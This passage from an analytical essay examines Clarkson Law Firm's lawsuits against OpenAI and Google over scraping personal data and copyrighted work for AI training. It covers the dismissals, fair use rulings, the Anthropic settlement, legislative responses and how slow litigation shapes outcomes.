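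He gives a more general answer on the firm's campaign website, where he describes a chance "to balance the hunger for innovation" with individual protections, privacy and security. The phrase is reasonable but leaves open where the balance lies. His colleague Tracey Cowan came closer to answering the charge. She said in the firm's press release that Google has "every resource to collect data in a lawful way" and could set the standard for the industry. She is claiming that Google, at least, can afford to get consent, and that claim can be checked.

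The firm's requested remedies make Clarkson's answer harder to accept. It asked for a temporary freeze on commercial access to Google's generative AI tools and on their commercial development until "reasonable guardrails" were in place. It also wanted an independent AI Council to approve each use of the products before Google released it. The freeze would have had no fixed end, and the council's members could have prolonged it by disagreeing.

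In Clarkson's favour, the freeze covered only commercial work, and plaintiffs' lawyers often request more than they expect to get. But the freeze fits the consent argument badly. The father's photograph would have stayed in the training data throughout, and nobody would have asked for his consent. An order against training new models on data taken without permission would have served him better and left Bard running. A freeze on Google would also have left Meta and other developers free to continue the same practice. On this point the charge of opposing innovation is fair, at least against the complaint, but a demand for consent or payment deserves it less.

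### Can consent rules and AI development coexist?

Brookings argues that they can, and favours an opt-in rule. It cites an estimate by Peter Csathy, an AI expert, that the major companies have spent about $1 billion on licensing content, roughly 0.1 percent of what they expect to spend on AI. If so, they could pay for far more content than they do. The figure supports Cowan's claim for publishers, which are easy to find and have set prices. It is little evidence of what it would cost to find and ask millions of people like the father.

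Brookings also points to European privacy law, under which technology companies have kept innovating. The comparison is loose, since European law allows some uses of personal data without consent. Bard is a more precise example. Google put off launching it in Europe over privacy concerns, then released it there in mid-July 2023, the same week Clarkson's firm sued. The privacy rules delayed the product by some weeks without destroying it, but they did not require Google to get consent from everyone whose posts it had used.

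*The Great Scrape*, an article in the California Law Review, finds scraping at odds with the basic principles of privacy law, but warns that a world without it would "hobble the internet, stunt the development of AI" and frustrate research. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* adds that deciding the copyright cases wrongly could hurt the United States in its rivalry with China. That rivalry is a strong argument against a freeze, but a much weaker one against a fee that rich companies could pay.

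Smaller companies are a harder problem for Clarkson. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) recounts how Ross Intelligence, a start-up, tried to license legal summaries from Westlaw, the dominant research service, to train a competing product. Westlaw refused and sued, and the lawsuit put Ross out of business. Getty Images, which owns hundreds of millions of pictures, asked a court to order the destruction of the image generator Stable Diffusion and soon afterwards launched its own generator, trained on its own library. Its generator is evidence against Google's sledgehammer claim because it shows that a company can build generative AI from material it controls, though few companies control that much.

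Naidu (2026), in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, tracked policy changes through 2025 and found large technology companies taking more user data for AI training, on terms that differed between countries. LinkedIn, for example, began using members' profiles and public posts. A consent rule that accepted a click on such terms would favor these companies over start-ups, which can't put a new agreement in front of hundreds of millions of users at once. To avoid this, Clarkson would need the stricter consent he described to Axios, with a real option to refuse and keep using the service.

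## What the courts did, and whether lawsuits can stand in for laws

In June 2023 Clarkson told The Washington Post that he wanted a court to set guardrails on how companies train AI models and pay people for their data. By late 2026 no judge had set any in his cases against OpenAI and Google. Two judges dismissed his firm's privacy complaints in 2024 without deciding whether the scraping was lawful, and the Google suit continues only as a copyright case.

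### Why go to court first

In his 2023 essay, Clarkson argued that government moves too slowly and that courts should apply existing laws. Privacy and consumer-protection law predates ChatGPT and has no exception for it. A judge eventually has to rule on a motion, while a legislature can leave a bill in committee for years. A suit can also force a developer to hand over records of its training data. Clarkson Law Firm now says the litigation is "pushing AI companies toward greater disclosure and accountability".

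Other plaintiffs' lawyers reason the same way. Labaton's *The Recorder Interviews Partners Carol C Villegas and Michael P Canty* covers suits over chatbots that harm children. Villegas credits lawsuits for the controls that Instagram and Snapchat have introduced for teenagers. Canty thinks it is good that Congress deliberates slowly, but says that if it will not regulate AI, "we're going to litigate it". Both have the same financial stake as Clarkson. Villegas may well be right about Instagram, but legislators and parents were also pressing the company, so it is hard to say how much the suits achieved alone.

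Solow-Niederman (2024), a law professor at George Washington University, makes the case without that stake. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* argues that judges who decide AI cases are already regulating AI. She cites the firm's OpenAI and Google suits to show how litigation can put a public worry on the agenda, and says courts may be the only practical option when politics is gridlocked. But she warns that courts tend to dismiss privacy claims unless the plaintiffs can describe a concrete injury. A California judge had already dismissed privacy claims against the software site GitHub because the plaintiffs did not say which sensitive information was at issue.

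### Two dismissals

The firm dropped *P.M. v. OpenAI* in September 2023, less than three months after filing it, but without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could sue again. A second privacy suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed on 5 September, was already before the same court and later became *Cousart v. OpenAI*. Brittain (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*, reports that Clarkson Law Firm and the personal-injury firm Morgan & Morgan represented the plaintiffs in the second suit, and quotes Clarkson as their attorney.

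Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed *Cousart* on 24 May 2024. In a two-page ruling, he wrote that "unnecessary and distracting allegations" in the 204-page complaint made it nearly impossible to tell whether the legal claims were adequate. The lawyers had written more than three pages on copyright without making a copyright claim, and had added "rhetoric and policy grievances that are not suitable for resolution by federal courts". He said AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but the plaintiffs were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He let them file a corrected complaint, and Clarkson promised one with "the requested precision and brevity".

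Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the Google complaint the next month. By then its lead plaintiff, J.L., was suing under her own name, Jill Leovy. The judge's order, quoted in *Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy* on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, contains almost no analysis of its own. She cited Chhabria's concerns, noted that the two cases shared plaintiffs, lawyers and claims, and gave Leovy 21 days to file again.

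Neither judge decided whether a company may scrape personal information to train a model, whether people own their data, or whether a post that anyone can read may still be private in some respects. Another plaintiff can therefore raise the same questions.

Even so, these orders count against Clarkson's strategy. He went to court for an answer and did not get one, for a reason his side could have avoided. The firm's first OpenAI complaint, with its pages on autonomous weapons and human extinction, had the same fault. A judge would have found it much harder to dismiss a twenty-page complaint about one person's medical photographs without addressing the law.

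### From everyone who posts to copyright owners

The Google case continued under its old docket number. The court combined it with *Zhang v. Google*, a suit by visual artists, and the combined case is now called *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, before Judge Eumi Lee. Clarkson Law Firm, one of four firms leading the case, seeks "consent, credit, and compensation" for creators and an injunction against future harm.

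In 2023 the firm had also wanted to represent everyone whose personal information Google took, but that class is no longer part of the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v Google in AI lawsuit* explains that in April 2025 Lee also rejected the lawyers' definition of the class of copyright owners. It was a "fail-safe" class, meaning that a person belonged to it only if Google had infringed that person's rights. Nobody could know who was in such a class until the case was over, and if Google won, the class would be empty and the result would bind no one. The replacement covered anyone in the United States who owned a US copyright in a work that Google used for training.

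Ordinary people lost a lot from the change. US law generally requires the father to register the copyright in his birthday photograph before he can sue, and hardly anyone registers family snapshots. The woman with the plum cake has an even weaker claim, because copyright does not protect a list of ingredients. The guests in the photograph, who never posted anything, have no claim.

The lawyers gained a claim for which US copyright law sets damages of at least $750 per infringed work, without proof of loss, if the work was registered in time. Google's objection that the property claims were really copyright claims also no longer matters. But the plaintiffs now have to overcome fair use.

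Even this narrower case has moved slowly. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Lee dismissed the claims about ten of Google's models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models. Claims about Gemini, Google's main model, went ahead. The plaintiffs asked her to certify the class in October 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation* reports that a day before the hearing on 20 February 2026, she paused the exchange of evidence until she rules on certification.

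Much of that hearing concerned permission. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) describes the broad licences Google holds for material on its many platforms. One photographer may have licensed a picture to Google by uploading it, while another never used a Google service, so a judge may have to examine each case separately. This difficulty, which Katherine Gardner raised in 2023 about people who post comments, also affects professional artists.

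Lee had still not ruled by 19 October 2026, three years and three months after the firm filed the suit. Creators also disagree about who should represent them. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) reports that seven textbook authors want to join the case and lead their own subclass. The existing lead lawyers say the proposed class for books already includes them. Google called the request "too little, too late" and argued that textbooks show why the court needs separate proof for each work. Lee will hear the matter on 6 January 2027. The publishers Hachette and Cengage had also asked to join, then withdrew and sued Google in New York. The textbook authors' request suggests that a class of nearly every internet user would have been far harder to hold together.

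### What judges have decided about training

Two federal judges in California ruled on fair use two days apart in June 2025, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria, the judge from *Cousart*, ruled for Meta. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) calls the rulings opposite, which is too strong. Both judges found that the training was transformative and that the plaintiffs had failed to show market harm.

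They differed about future cases. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, Chhabria's view is that such training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering". Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* says that Chhabria showed other authors how to prove market harm. So although he told Clarkson's clients that they were not at a town hall meeting, he was hardly hostile to suits against AI developers. In both cases he faulted how the plaintiffs' lawyers had presented their claims.

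The first appeals ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the developer, Ross Intelligence, the start-up that had tried to license Westlaw's legal summaries. According to the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), contractors for Ross wrote about 25,000 training memos and used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short statements of a point of law, to frame the questions. The trial judge had found 2,243 headnotes copied so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The three appeals judges agreed that this was not fair use, because Ross had used the material for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete directly with it.

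Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did "a disservice to fair use". The ruling may apply less broadly than the Copyright Alliance hopes or Authors Alliance fears. Ross's tool returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no new text, and the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Still, their emphasis on competition fits the distinction Giordano drew for CNN in 2023 between linking to a work and replacing it.

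US courts had not settled the law on AI training by 5 November 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. In October, a California judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence in a dispute over song lyrics, as Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports. At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

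### Three thousand dollars a book

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz*, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work. Martínez-Olguín, the judge who had dismissed Leovy's complaint, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. The sum per work is four times the legal minimum of $750. Lawyers' fees reduce it to roughly $2,800 before other costs, and authors often have to share what remains with their publishers.

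That is about a hundred times the $30 per person that $3 billion would have given 100 million people in the OpenAI suit, largely because fewer people were sharing the money. The settlement administrator could also list the works and write to nearly 595,000 possible claimants, with help from publishers and writers' organisations, whereas there is no such list of people who once posted a recipe.

Anthropic paid over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, not for training, which Alsup had already held lawful. The company said that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The authors gave up only claims over acquisition and copying up to 25 August 2025, and can still sue over later conduct or over what the models produce. A developer that buys one copy of each book could read the outcome as permission to carry on training.

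The fees are relevant to the complaint that such suits enrich lawyers. The authors' lawyers first asked for 20 percent of the fund, then lowered their request to 12.5 percent. Martínez-Olguín awarded them about 6.8 percent, or $101.56 million, but held back a tenth of that until they account for the payments. The usual 25 percent would have been $375 million.

### What legislatures and regulators did meanwhile

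California's governor signed the Training Data Transparency Act in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets and state whether these include personal information or copyrighted work. The European Union has required a public summary of training content from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

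| | Disclosure | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public summary of datasets | Mostly opt-out, with wide exemptions for public information | None |
| European Union | Public summary of training content | Copyright owners can opt out; personal data needs a legal basis, which may be something other than consent | No general fee for training |
| Congress | Bills only | A 2025 Senate bill would require prior consent | The same bill would let people sue for damages |
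| Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents in an investigation | Can act against unfair or deceptive uses of data | No general fee for training |

Two legislatures acted on disclosure before a class had been certified in the Google case. The resulting summaries are too coarse for the father to find his blog in one. Plaintiffs' lawyers can get far more detail by demanding files, but the public rarely sees it. For example, Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted that Anthropic's brief opposing class certification in another case was heavily redacted.

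Clarkson's complaint that government is slow is much fairer when it comes to consent and payment. The Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let people sue a company that trains on their personal data or copyrighted work without express prior consent. The bill is close to the rule Clarkson described to Axios, but it has not become law. It would rely on lawsuits for enforcement, so passing it would create more work for firms like his.

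In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, used existing law to make Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models built with its users' pictures. But Everalbum had misled its own customers. The agency would find it harder to use the same power on behalf of someone whose public web page a developer copied without promising them anything.

### What delay does to a case

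Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that slow courts make rulings in favour of AI companies more likely. While a case drags on, companies invest and customers come to rely on the product. A judge who might have ruled against the industry in 2023, when it was small, now has to consider that the same ruling could wreck a huge one. He counts 105 copyright suits against AI companies. In the first months of 2026, the docket in The New York Times's case against OpenAI grew from filing 1,082 to filing 1,266, with many of the new filings devoted to disputes over evidence. Over the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

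He wants legislators to rely more on agency rules, clear safe harbours and independent auditors, and he wants judges to move faster. He also says he tends to hope the "training is fair use" side will win, so the delay he criticises suits his preference.

Ritti (2026) reports in *Effectiveness of US class copyright claims against AI called into question* that experts also warn AI is changing faster than courts can rule. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, predicted in Law360's *Attys Worry OpenAI IP Row Will Drag On Amid AI Policy Push* that a clear answer would take years.

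The argument applies to Clarkson with some force. When his firm asked for a freeze on Google's commercial AI in July 2023, Bard was a few months old. The same order today would disrupt far more businesses, and a consent rule would require developers to undo far more training. Courts can act quickly when someone asks for emergency relief against a clear and immediate injury. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Anthropic, which promptly won an injunction against the Department of Defense. People whose old posts are already in a model can't easily show that kind of urgency.

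But his alternatives need a legislature or an agency willing to act, and he concedes that Congress is not at its most responsive. Neither Congress nor the European Union has made an AI company pay authors anything close to $1.5 billion. Clarkson wanted both compensation for specific past wrongs and a rule for everyone, and private lawsuits have done better at securing the first.

### The firm's other AI suits

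Clarkson Law Firm's later cases mostly concern such definite wrongs. The firm's own list of its press coverage includes suits against two health insurers. The firm alleged that Cigna used an algorithm to deny claims in batches of hundreds or thousands, and that UnitedHealth cut off elderly patients' care with a tool that was wrong 90 percent of the time. Each plaintiff can produce an insurance policy and a refusal, and a judge can compare them without deciding who owns the data on the internet.

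The false-advertising suit that Apple settled for $250 million also had a simple basis. Customers had paid a known price for a product, and their lawyers could have made the same argument about a camera that did not work. Clarkson Law Firm notes that the court appointed Clarkson co-lead counsel. The firm sued in March 2025 and had its settlement by mid-2026. At that point, the court had still not ruled on the class in the Google case, which was filed twenty months before the Apple suit.
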